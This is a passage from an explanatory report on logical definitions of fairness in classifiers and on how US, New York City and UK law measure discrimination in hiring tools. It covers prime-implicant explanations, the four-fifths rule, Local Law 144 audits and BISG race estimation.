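In the first example, a company pays a bonus to employees who are male and achieved their goals, or female and achieved their goals. "Male" and "female" are separate yes-or-no features, and both are protected. The example assumes that every employee is exactly one of the two. Under that assumption the rule amounts to "achieved their goals", which is the only minimal reason for any decision, so the rule is fair. If every combination of features counted, the rule would look unfair, because someone who achieved their goals but is neither male nor female would get no bonus, while an otherwise identical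 man would. At a company that records some employees as neither, the rule would exclude those employees.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) shows that impossible people can badly distort a test for bias. An unbiased tool becomes biased under Darwiche and Hirth's definition if its decision is reversed for one impossible person who differs from a real person only in the protected feature. This happens even though the tool's decisions about real people stay the same.

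However, leaving out impossible people can hide discrimination. Suppose a company refuses a bonus to all women, and the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave. An auditor examines the case of a woman who took the leave. Changing "female" to "male" on her record would describe a man who took the leave, which the law makes impossible. The auditor therefore can't find a counterexample, a possible person who differs from her only in sex, even though the company refuses the bonus to every woman.

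Looking for a minimal reason without a protected feature also fails. Everyone who took the leave is a woman, so "took the leave" is a minimal sufficient reason for the refusal, and it does not include sex. Cooper and Bousdira compare how many people each reason covers and keep only the broader one, which they call a prime-implicant explanation. "Took the leave" covers only some women and "female" covers all of them, so "female" is the only explanation left and the refusal is unfair.

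Formally, let cov(S) be the set of possible people who agree with x on S. S is a prime-implicant explanation of κ(x) if:

1. κ(y) = κ(x) for every y in cov(S);
2. no proper subset of S meets condition 1;
3. no set T that meets conditions 1 and 2 covers everyone in cov(S) and others besides.

Cooper and Bousdira propose to call a decision fair if at least one such explanation contains no protected feature.

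In their adoption example, a verdict changes from fair to unfair. An agency uses three features: whether the child and the first parent are of the same race (s₁), whether the child and the second parent are of the same race (s₂), and whether the two parents are of the same race (s). The agency considers it legitimate to match children with parents by race, but it treats s as a protected feature because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. It approves an adoption if s₁ and s₂ are both true, or if both are false and s is true.

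Consider an approved family in which all three are of the same race. Going by the formula alone, the only explanation is "s₁ and s₂", which is fair. Now add the fact that if two of the three features are true, so is the third. Only five kinds of family remain:

| s₁ | s₂ | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
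| 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |

The agency approves all couples of the same race and no others. "s" covers both approved kinds of family, but "s₁ and s₂" covers only the first, so "s" is the only explanation left, and the decision is unfair.

The added fact is open to dispute. A mixed-race child might count as the same race as both a Black parent and a white parent, although the parents differ in race. If the agency classifies people this way, a sixth kind of family is possible, with s₁ and s₂ true and s false, and the rule approves it. Then "s₁ and s₂" covers a family that "s" does not, so it is an explanation again and the decision is existentially fair.

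Laws can have the same effect. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a rule favours everyone with exactly one spouse, and also unmarried men. If the law permits several spouses, the only explanation for favouring a man with one spouse is "one spouse", since the rule does not favour a man with two. If the law permits only one, "male" is enough by itself and becomes a second explanation. The same decision is universally fair under the first law and only existentially fair under the second.

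### Three definitions of a fair classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns each person to a class, such as "shortlist" or "reject". Cooper and Bousdira compare three definitions of a fair one:

- **Constrained fairness through unawareness:** any two possible people with the same unprotected features receive the same decision.
- **Existential fairness:** every decision has at least one prime-implicant explanation without a protected feature.
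- **Universal fairness:** no prime-implicant explanation of any decision contains a protected feature.

Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies unawareness. The reverse implications can fail, but all three definitions are equivalent when no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones.

Existential and universal fairness differ when an unprotected feature is a perfect proxy for a protected one, meaning that the two always have the same value. A rule based on either feature then has two equally broad explanations, one based on each feature, so it is existentially fair but not universally fair. United Kingdom courts, however, can treat the use of such a proxy as direct discrimination.

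A rule can satisfy unawareness but fail existential fairness. Suppose a company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave before or after a birth, unless they work part-time and took both leaves. The rule does not use sex as a condition, so it satisfies unawareness. But company policy requires women who give birth to take both leaves, and part-time men cannot take both. A part-time woman has therefore taken either both leaves or neither, and the rule refuses her either way. If she took both, the only prime-implicant explanation of the refusal is "female and part-time".

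The stricter definitions are also harder to check. Cooper and Bousdira give these results for classifiers that are quick to run:

| Definition | Checking one decision | Checking a whole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained unawareness | – | coNP-complete |
| Existential fairness | in Σ₃ᴾ | in Π₄ᴾ |
| Universal fairness | in Π₃ᴾ | in Π₃ᴾ |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is two people with the same unprotected features and different decisions. A standard solver for logical formulas can search for such a pair in one call. The other classes belong to the polynomial hierarchy, in which each level adds one more switch between "for every" and "there is". Existential fairness of a classifier has the most switches, because for every person there must be a reason that survives comparison with every rival reason. These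 higher classes are upper bounds, and the exact difficulty is unknown.

The constraints are called loose if a person's unprotected features never reveal a protected feature, unless that protected feature also reveals all the unprotected features. In deployments where the constraints are loose, unawareness guarantees existential fairness, so the easier check for unawareness is enough. An auditor can test for looseness once, before seeing any classifier.

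Ignatiev and colleagues ran the unawareness check, without constraints, on models trained on the Adult, COMPAS and German datasets and on Ricci, a dataset about a promotion exam for firefighters. The average test time ranged from 0.36 seconds on Ricci to 87 seconds on German, and the models passed only 2 of 110 tests. A failure shows that at least one pair of profiles receives different decisions, but not how many real people the difference affects. The formula also covers every combination of features. COMPAS has a separate yes-or-no feature for each race, so some failures may involve impossible profiles, like that of the employee who is neither male nor female.

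Ignatiev and colleagues also tested the datasets, calling one biased if it contains two people with the same unprotected features, different protected features and different outcomes. Adult and COMPAS were biased, and German and Ricci were not. The German result is weak evidence of fairness, because that dataset describes 1,000 people with 1,073 yes-or-no features, so few people are likely to have the same unprotected features. They acknowledge the extreme case in which a bank's records include account numbers as an unprotected feature, so no two clients match and any model passes the fairness test.

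### Reasons that apply to only one group

Suppose the company with the parental-leave problem changes its rule to refuse the bonus to everyone who took the leave and pay it to everyone else. Only women lose the bonus, but the rule is universally fair under Cooper and Bousdira's definition. "Female" is no longer a sufficient reason for refusal, because women who did not take the leave get the bonus. The only explanation of any decision is whether the person took the leave.

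Cooper and Bousdira handle cases like this by extending the list of protected features, for example to maternity leave. They warn against adding every feature linked to a protected one. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, so "employed" would be added too, and a lender could not consider whether an applicant has a job. One option is to protect whatever a protected feature causes, directly or indirectly, according to a causal diagram. Even then, some effects may be acceptable grounds for a decision, and Cooper and Bousdira leave it to experts in each field to judge which ones are.

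*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes including such judgments in a system's written requirements. The requirements should name the people to protect, the protected characteristics, the notion of fairness, and any attributes whose use is justified despite a discriminatory effect, such as eyesight for a driving test. Even within one bank, an attribute can be justified for one purpose but not another. A component that checks for money laundering may lawfully use nationality to calculate a risk score. If a second component uses that score to set credit limits, nationality influences those limits even though nobody has justified its use for that purpose.

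Sonna and Grastien include proxies in their definition of bias. A feature is a proxy if, in some context, the background facts alone don't determine the value of the protected feature, but they do once the proxy's value is added. An explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but covers only people who share the same value of it. A decision is biased if every explanation for it either includes the protected feature or is such a factor. The revised bonus rule is biased under this definition because "took the leave" covers only women. The two definitions therefore give opposite results for the same rule, facts and list of protected features.

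Sonna and Grastien's worked examples use a simplified version of the German credit data and a small neural network. In the records, no single woman borrowed to buy a car, which they treat as a background fact. Yahya, a single man who wants a car loan, receives a good credit rating. The explanation for his rating combines his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the loan and his being single. It does not mention sex, but given the background fact, only men can satisfy it, so Sonna and Grastien classify the decision as biased. Under their definition, a decision is biased only if all its explanations are, but they present only one for Yahya.

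The background fact, which rules out single women seeking car loans, is also doubtful. Single women do buy cars, and their absence from 1,000 records doesn't show that none will ever apply. Sonna and Grastien's own appendix has a counterexample in Hawa, a single woman who wants a car loan. They remove her features one at a time and restore a feature only if the decision could change without it. Her age, account balance, last loan's length and loan purpose remain.

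Sonna and Grastien then judge Yahya's decision fair despite the bias. They pair his explanation with one for women who are not single but have the same age, savings and loan-length values, and the network rates these women as good risks too. They conclude that bias can be necessary for fairness. The conclusion depends on the pairing, which treats a single man who wants a car as equivalent to a woman who is not single. That equivalence needs a justification, as does the measure of similarity in individual fairness.

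### What is true and what the system knows

An explanation shows which features guarantee a decision, but not what information the system had when deciding. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (Belle, 2023) defines fairness for an agent that acts in several steps, such as looking up records and then approving loans. The logic distinguishes "x is male", which is true or false in the world, from "the agent knows that x is male", which requires x to be male in every situation compatible with the agent's information.

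A sequence of steps is fair through unawareness if the agent ends up knowing that it has reached its goal and the following holds from start to finish, where K means "the agent knows that":

¬∃x K Male(x)

Suppose a man and a woman apply for loans, and the agent approves both without looking up their sex. One of them is male, but the agent does not know this, so the definition holds. If the agent looks up the man's sex first, the definition fails even if the agent then approves both loans, because it prohibits knowing his sex, whether or not the agent uses that knowledge.

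This definition does not need a separate list of proxies, because an agent in this logic knows everything that follows from what it knows. If the agent knows that an applicant went to Eton and that Eton is a school for boys, it also knows that the applicant is male.

The printed formula has a gap. It rules out knowing that someone is male, but it still allows an agent to look up every woman and learn that she is not male. Adding "and ¬∃x K ¬Male(x)" would close the gap. A harder problem is that knowledge here means certainty, so an agent that can infer an applicant's sex from a CV with 99% confidence does not "know" it. Belle notes that the account is not yet probabilistic and suggests degrees of belief as an extension.

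An agent's ignorance of gender also cannot correct an unfair starting point. In Belle's example, the man is eligible for promotion and the woman is not. An agent that knows who is eligible, but not who is male, can promote the man and satisfy unawareness. Belle therefore adds weak equity, which requires that at least one man and at least one woman in fact be eligible, whatever the agent knows.

### Reasons and rates

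Belle's version of demographic parity requires the agent to know that all men and all women receive the benefit. It contains no rates, so a tool that shortlists 60% of each group fails it. Kawamoto (2019), in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, shows how to include rates in a two-valued logic. A formula can state that two groups are indistinguishable in their outcomes, and it is either true or false of a dataset. The numbers are in the interpretation of "indistinguishable", which sets a threshold ε on the distance between outcomes.

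An extended version, *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020), describes the check as splitting the dataset into two groups, such as men and women, and measuring the distance between them. One distance that Kawamoto defines, total variation, is the largest difference between the groups' probabilities for any set of outcomes. For the hiring tool, it equals the difference between the selection rates. The formula is two-valued, but whether it is true depends on the size of that difference and, again, on the choice of ε.

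Definitions based on reasons have no such measure of the gap, and two invented hiring tools show how far reasons and rates can diverge:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Reject anyone who has had a career break | Shortlist men with a degree and women without one |
| Applicants | 40 of 100 men and 55 of 100 women have had a break | Half of each sex have a degree |
| Selection rates | 60% of men, 45% of women | 50% of each |
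| Explanation of each decision | Career break, or none | Sex and degree together |

If sex is the only protected feature, tool A is universally fair. It would still be universally fair if 95 of the 100 women had taken a break and it shortlisted only 5% of the women, because a correlation with exceptions is not a constraint. Every decision by tool B is unfair, but under the fuzzy definition of Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, its equal selection rates make it fully fair in all three logics.

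The two-valued approach is more useful to a person who challenges a rejection, because it identifies the features that determined the decision and can prove that they did. It requires a complete formal description of the tool and a reliable list of constraints, which an outside auditor may not have. An auditor can compute selection rates from a table of decisions alone, and these rates show how large a disparity is. The graded definition also requires degrees of group membership, which the table may not include.

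An auditor could report both. The share of decisions with no permissible explanation lies between 0 and 1, so it could serve as the truth degree of "this tool decides on protected grounds". It is 0 for tool A and 1 for tool B. If the company adds career breaks to its protected features, the share for tool A rises from 0 to 1, even though the tool makes the same decisions.

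## United States hiring rules that supply a number

Fairness definitions based on rates and those based on reasons both require someone to decide how large a gap matters and which groups to compare. US regulators have made some of these decisions for hiring. Federal guidelines from 1978 set a threshold for comparing selection rates, and a New York City law requires some employers to publish the ratio between those rates.

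### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted jointly, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. The rule concerns "adverse impact", a substantially worse outcome for a race, sex or ethnic group. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths as such evidence (EEOC, 2024). The text does not mention a rate of exactly four-fifths.

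The hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.75 is therefore evidence of adverse impact. In Product logic, where e is 1 minus the ratio, a ratio below 0.8 means e is above 0.2.

The rule specifies several things that the fuzzy definition leaves to its users. It compares selection rates, not rejection rates, and always measures against the group with the highest selection rate. Under the Guidelines, employers should keep records by sex and by a list of races and ethnic groups, but the list does not include combinations such as Black women. The Guidelines exclude age and disability, so the older women whom the tool shortlists at 30% would count only as women.

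The figure of 0.8 has no deep justification. According to Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, it comes from a panel that advised California's employment regulator in 1971, where some members wanted 70% and others 90%.

### Exceptions and open questions

The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. A gap that fails the test may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. With 20 applicants of each sex, one more woman on the shortlist would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.83. With 100 of each, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

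A gap that passes the four-fifths test may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply, and the tool shortlists 60% of the men and 51% of the women. The ratio is 0.85, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times, and 180 more women would have been shortlisted at the men's rate. The Guidelines do not specify how many women would make the difference practically significant.

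The ratio also depends on who counts as an applicant. If 20 of 100 women give up halfway through the online form, and the company counts only completed applications, the women's rate is 45/80, or 56%, and the ratio rises to 0.94. The Guidelines partly cover this problem, because a smaller gap may count as adverse impact if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. To apply this rule, an auditor would need to know why the women gave up, which the table of decisions does not show.

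Conversely, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if a recruitment campaign makes the pool "atypical", as when the company advertises widely to women and attracts many who would not usually apply.

Whether a selection process appears to have an adverse impact can also depend on which stage is measured. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" approach, the agencies usually examine the whole process first, and look at its parts only if the whole has an adverse impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982, state employees seeking promotion had to pass a written exam. 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted about 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, so the exam had an adverse impact on Black candidates but the whole process did not. The Court held that the final result was no defence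 against a claim by people who had failed the exam. The agencies can therefore use the bottom line to choose cases, but it does not protect an employer from a lawsuit.

If an employer has no data on adverse impact, and a group makes up a smaller share of its workforce than of the labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

### From evidence to a violation

The agencies call the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb. EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines describes it as a practical way to direct enforcement towards serious discrepancies, and says the agencies do not intend it as a legal definition.

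The legal test comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A claim of disparate impact challenges a practice that looks neutral but affects one group more harshly. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the claim's three steps. First, the person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

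In logical notation:

U ↔ C ∧ (¬J ∨ A)

U stands for unlawful discrimination of this type, C for proof that the practice causes the disparity, J for proof that it is job-related and necessary, and A for proof that the employer refuses a suitable alternative. Business necessity is negated here, as in the corrected version of the exception that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos proposed.

A ratio below 0.8 is evidence for C but doesn't prove it, because the gap might come from chance or from another part of the process. The ratio has no bearing on J or A, so a weightlifting test for firefighters with a ratio of 0.5 might be lawful, while a general knowledge test for the same job with a ratio of 0.78 might be unlawful.

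### The number outside its original setting

Researchers have used the figure without these steps. Watkins, McKenna and Chen criticize the field of algorithmic fairness for treating one part of a legal procedure as the whole law in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). The same mistake appears in a tutorial for AI Fairness 360, IBM's toolkit for measuring bias, which describes ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. Under the Guidelines, such a ratio means only that the agencies will generally not treat it as evidence of adverse impact.

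Researchers have also applied the threshold to false positive rates without justifying its use, and it is unclear which rates they should compare. Suppose a tool that looks for fraudulent applications wrongly flags 1% of honest men and 2% of honest women. The ratio is 0.5 if the auditor compares the shares who were flagged and 0.99 if the auditor compares the shares who were not. The Guidelines don't cover this choice, because they concern selection for jobs.

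*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitive and easy to calculate, but identifies many ambiguities in its definition and use, even in hiring.

### The federal position in late 2026

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* explained in 2023 how Title VII applied to software that selects workers. The federal government has since turned against disparate impact as a basis for liability. The Justice Department says the June 2026 opinion helps to implement Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump rejected the presumption that unequal outcomes show unlawful discrimination.

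The opinion concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Guidelines, is unconstitutional. It mainly argues that almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will adjust the results by race. In the running example, a company with 100 applicants of each sex could raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.82 by adding four women to the shortlist because they are women. That would be intentional discrimination against the men they displaced. Under the Guidelines, the company could instead show that the tool predicts job performance, or switch to one that predicts it equally well with a smaller gap.

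The detailed objections concern what an employer must prove once a gap appears, and not the figure of 0.8. The opinion keeps the three steps and changes the interpretation of each predicate:

| Predicate | Guidelines | Opinion of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C: the practice causes the disparity | If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer evaluates each part | The person complaining identifies the practice and proves that it caused the gap |
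| J: job-related and necessary | The employer normally produces a validity study | The practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose |
| A: a suitable alternative exists | The employer looks for alternatives as part of the study | The person complaining proves that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost |

A validity study can use data to show that a test predicts performance, or it can show that the test resembles the work or measures a characteristic important for the job. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. The Office would instead presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job-related.

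Suppose the hiring tool rejects everyone with a career break, which produces the rates of 60% and 45%. The company has no validity study, but argues plausibly that recent experience helps. Under the Guidelines, J is false, so the tool's use is unlawful if the gap counts as a disparate impact. Under the opinion, with the same formula, tool and data, J is true, and the use is lawful unless an applicant can prove that an equally effective alternative exists.

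Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion mischaracterizes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older approach. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks the legal test for any screening device, including an AI tool, should be whether it measures what the job requires.

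The opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private individuals or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). It has more effect on federal enforcement. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the EEOC intends to rely on disparate impact as little as possible. In October 2026 the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), and the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

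The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines too. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it has two separate plans. The first would rescind the part that interprets the law, which contains the four-fifths rule. The agency's schedule projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the rescission to the White House for review. The Guidelines stay in force until a final rule takes effect. The second plan would end the duty to keep records on selection by race and sex, and must go through public comment first.

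After rescission, the figure would remain in American law through the regulations of other federal agencies, which also contain the Guidelines. According to the EEOC's plan, rescission would not affect how those agencies use them. Ogletree Deakins considers it an open question whether courts would still treat the Guidelines' validation methods as persuasive. The firm advises employers to keep their validation records, because the employer's defence is part of the statute and may still depend on them.

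### New York City's impact ratios

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, uses the same ratio but sets no threshold. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

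The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules for the calculation. If a tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates, as in the federal rule. If it scores people, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of people in a category who score above the median for the whole sample.

Scoring rates don't depend on the employer's cutoff score, so the published impact ratio can be close to 1 even when the employer selects groups at very different rates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the company interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

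Auditors must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so they can find a disadvantage for Black women that would not show in the separate figures. Neither the audit nor the federal Guidelines cover age.

An auditor may leave out of the comparison any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report its size and selection rate. This exemption prevents some comparisons based on very few people. If five people from a small category apply and the tool shortlists four of them, every other category is compared against their 80% rate, and even the men's 60% gives a ratio of only 0.75. But a percentage is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough. Among 200 applicants, a category of five is 2.5% of the data and must be included. Among 100,000, the auditor may leave out a category of 1,900, which is enough for a reliable estimate.

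Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it, though the published figure might help someone bring a claim under another law. In terms of the fuzzy definition, the city specifies how to measure E in Product logic but does not define Fair.

Before there is anything to measure, the employer has to decide whether the law applies. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this condition in three cases:

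- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors have led to.

If a company gives equal weight to the tool's score, an interview and a work sample, the tool is exempt. If the weights are 34% for the score and 33% for each of the others, the company needs an audit. Few recruiters use explicit weights, and recruiters who believe they consider everything may still follow the score almost every time. The employer decides how to describe this process and therefore whether to commission an audit.

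The employer and the auditor also have to choose the data. They normally use records of the tool's past decisions, which may come from several employers that use the same product. The ratio could be 0.9 across all of these employers but 0.6 at one of them. If there are too few records for a meaningful analysis, the auditor can use test data but has to explain where it came from.

The city's law defines its groups as the categories that employers must report to the EEOC in an annual workforce survey. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending these reports, which it considered too burdensome (EEOC, 2026). On 8 December the commission voted 2–1 to end them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may now need its own list, because the federal duty its definition relies on is about to end.

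### Missing audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not use an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs doesn't substantially assist their decisions. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from violations, a result the researchers call "null compliance".

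Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, or employers with low ratios may have stopped using the tool or concluded that the law did not apply to them, instead of publishing the result. The 18 reports are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general, but they suggest that employers pay attention to the federal threshold even though the city did not adopt it.

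The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two complaints in about two years. Auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, and staff misdirected 75% of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Much of the difference comes from how closely each side looked, but the auditors' cases are also unconfirmed, because a public website rarely shows how much weight an employer gives to a score.

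Ogletree Deakins stress that federal deregulation does not reduce an employer's duties under state and local law. They note that more jurisdictions are requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools while the federal government withdraws its guidance.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio only if someone has recorded which group each applicant belongs to. Seyfarth explains that federal reporting and record-keeping rules gave employers the legal basis for collecting this information, so repealing them may make the data scarcer. Seyfarth also reports that Commissioner Kotagal defended the data at a commission meeting as necessary for disparate-impact analysis and validation studies. Lenders and insurers have long had the same problem because they often do not ask customers about race.

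A common solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used it in the 2010s to look for discrimination in car loans. The calculation is:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be scaled so that the probabilities for all groups add up to 1. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to one in every 100,000 Black Americans and three in every 100,000 white Americans. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 1 to 2, so someone with this surname and address has a one in three probability of being Black. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among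 people of the same race. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names.

The auditor must then turn these probabilities into selection rates. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, all of them either Black or white, and their names and addresses fall into three profiles:

| Profile | Applicants | Probability of being Black | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 50 |
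| 3 | 100 | 0.1 | 60 |

One method assigns a person to a race if the probability of that race reaches a cut-off such as 0.8, and leaves out everyone else. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 assigns everyone to the more likely race. Another method counts each applicant partly in both groups. An applicant in profile 2 adds 0.4 to the number of Black applicants and 0.6 to the number of white applicants. The weighted rate for Black applicants is (0.9 × 40 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 60) / (90 + 40 + 10), which is 62/140, or 44%.

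| Method | Rate for Black applicants | Rate for white applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.8 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 40% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Weighting by probability | 44% | 55% | 0.81 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule with either cut-off and passes it with weighting, although the applicants and the decisions are the same.

Weighting gives the right answer if the probabilities are accurate and the tool shortlists Black and white applicants within each profile at the same rate. But the second condition fails when the tool discriminates within a profile, which is some of the discrimination an auditor is looking for. Suppose that in profile 2 the tool shortlists 14 of the 40 Black applicants and 36 of the 60 white ones, while the rates within the other two profiles are equal. The true overall rates are then 40% for Black applicants and about 59% for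 white applicants, a ratio of 0.68. Weighting still gives 0.81 because the profiles' totals have not changed.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analysed both methods in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. In mortgage application data, cut-offs generally exaggerated the disparity, by amounts that depended strongly on the cut-off chosen, while weighting tended to understate it. A regulator might therefore prefer weighting to avoid false accusations, or a cut-off to avoid missing discrimination. New York City avoids the choice by not allowing auditors to infer race or sex in this way.

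The 0.4 for an applicant in profile 2 is a probability, not a degree of truth, because the applicant could change it to 0 or 1 by answering a question. Confusing the two can excuse discrimination. In Łukasiewicz logic, a tool is fully fair if the gap is no larger than 1 − s. If s is the degree to which the applicant belongs to the group, using 0.4 for s permits a gap of 60 percentage points. Once the applicant confirms being Black, s becomes 1 and no gap is permitted, so a company would benefit from knowing less about its applicants.

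A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using external data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In 2023, the state's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG and compare approval rates by race. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points would lead to further tests of the data behind the decisions, but would not by itself establish a violation.

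Colorado's figure limits the difference between two rates, while the four-fifths rule limits their ratio, so the two can give different results. Given enough applicants, approval rates of 95% and 89% would trigger Colorado's further tests, even though their ratio of 0.94 is well above four-fifths. Rates of 20% and 15.5% would not trigger those tests, but their ratio of 0.775 is below four-fifths.

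## United Kingdom and European law: legal tests without numbers

Equality law in the United Kingdom and the European Union has no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule or Colorado's five percentage points. Statutes and directives use predicates such as "particular disadvantage" and "proportionate", and a court or tribunal decides whether the facts of a case satisfy them. British and EU law share most of these predicates because much of the British legislation implemented EU directives while the UK was a member.

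### Indirect discrimination as a formula

The official *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) describe indirect discrimination as the effect of a policy that treats everybody alike but particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. Section 19 of the UK Parliament's *Equality Act 2010* sets four conditions. For an employer's rule and a rejected applicant, they amount to:

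Ind ↔ N ∧ G ∧ V ∧ ¬J

- N: the employer applies, or would apply, the rule to people outside the protected group as well.
- G: the rule puts, or would put, the group at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
- V: the rule puts, or would put, this applicant at that disadvantage.
- J: the employer shows that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

J is true only if the employer proves that the rule is justified. An employer with a good reason for a rule but no evidence of it therefore loses. Unlike the American formula, this one has no separate clause for less harmful alternatives. If the claimant suggests one, or one is obvious, the tribunal considers it when deciding whether the employer's means are proportionate.

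The tribunal has the final word on every predicate, but the parties bring the evidence:

| Predicate | Who has to establish it | Usual evidence | Does it come in degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: the rule applies to all | The claimant, though the parties often agree | Policy documents, the tool's settings | No |
| G: group disadvantage | The claimant | Statistics, or a familiar fact such as average height | Yes, in the size of the gap and how long it lasts |
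| V: personal disadvantage | The claimant, but the employer can rebut it | The claimant's own result | Hardly |
| J, first part: legitimate aim | The employer | The purpose of the rule | Hardly |
| J, second part: proportionate means | The employer | How much the rule is needed, whom it harms, what else would work | Yes |

Although two of the predicates come in degrees, the tribunal must answer yes or no to each.

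The UK Supreme Court interpreted G and V in a judgment on two disputes, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017). In one of them, the Home Office required staff to pass a skills test before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. Each gap had about a one in a thousand likelihood of arising by chance, but nobody knew the reason for either. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove the reason. The court held that claimants must show that the rule causes the disadvantage but need not explain why. This should help applicants rejected by an opaque tool, since they could rely on a gap without knowing which features produced it.

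The Home Office also worried that people who failed for unrelated reasons would benefit from the claim. The court replied that an employer may show a candidate failed because he did not prepare or went to the wrong place. V is then false for that candidate, although G is still true.

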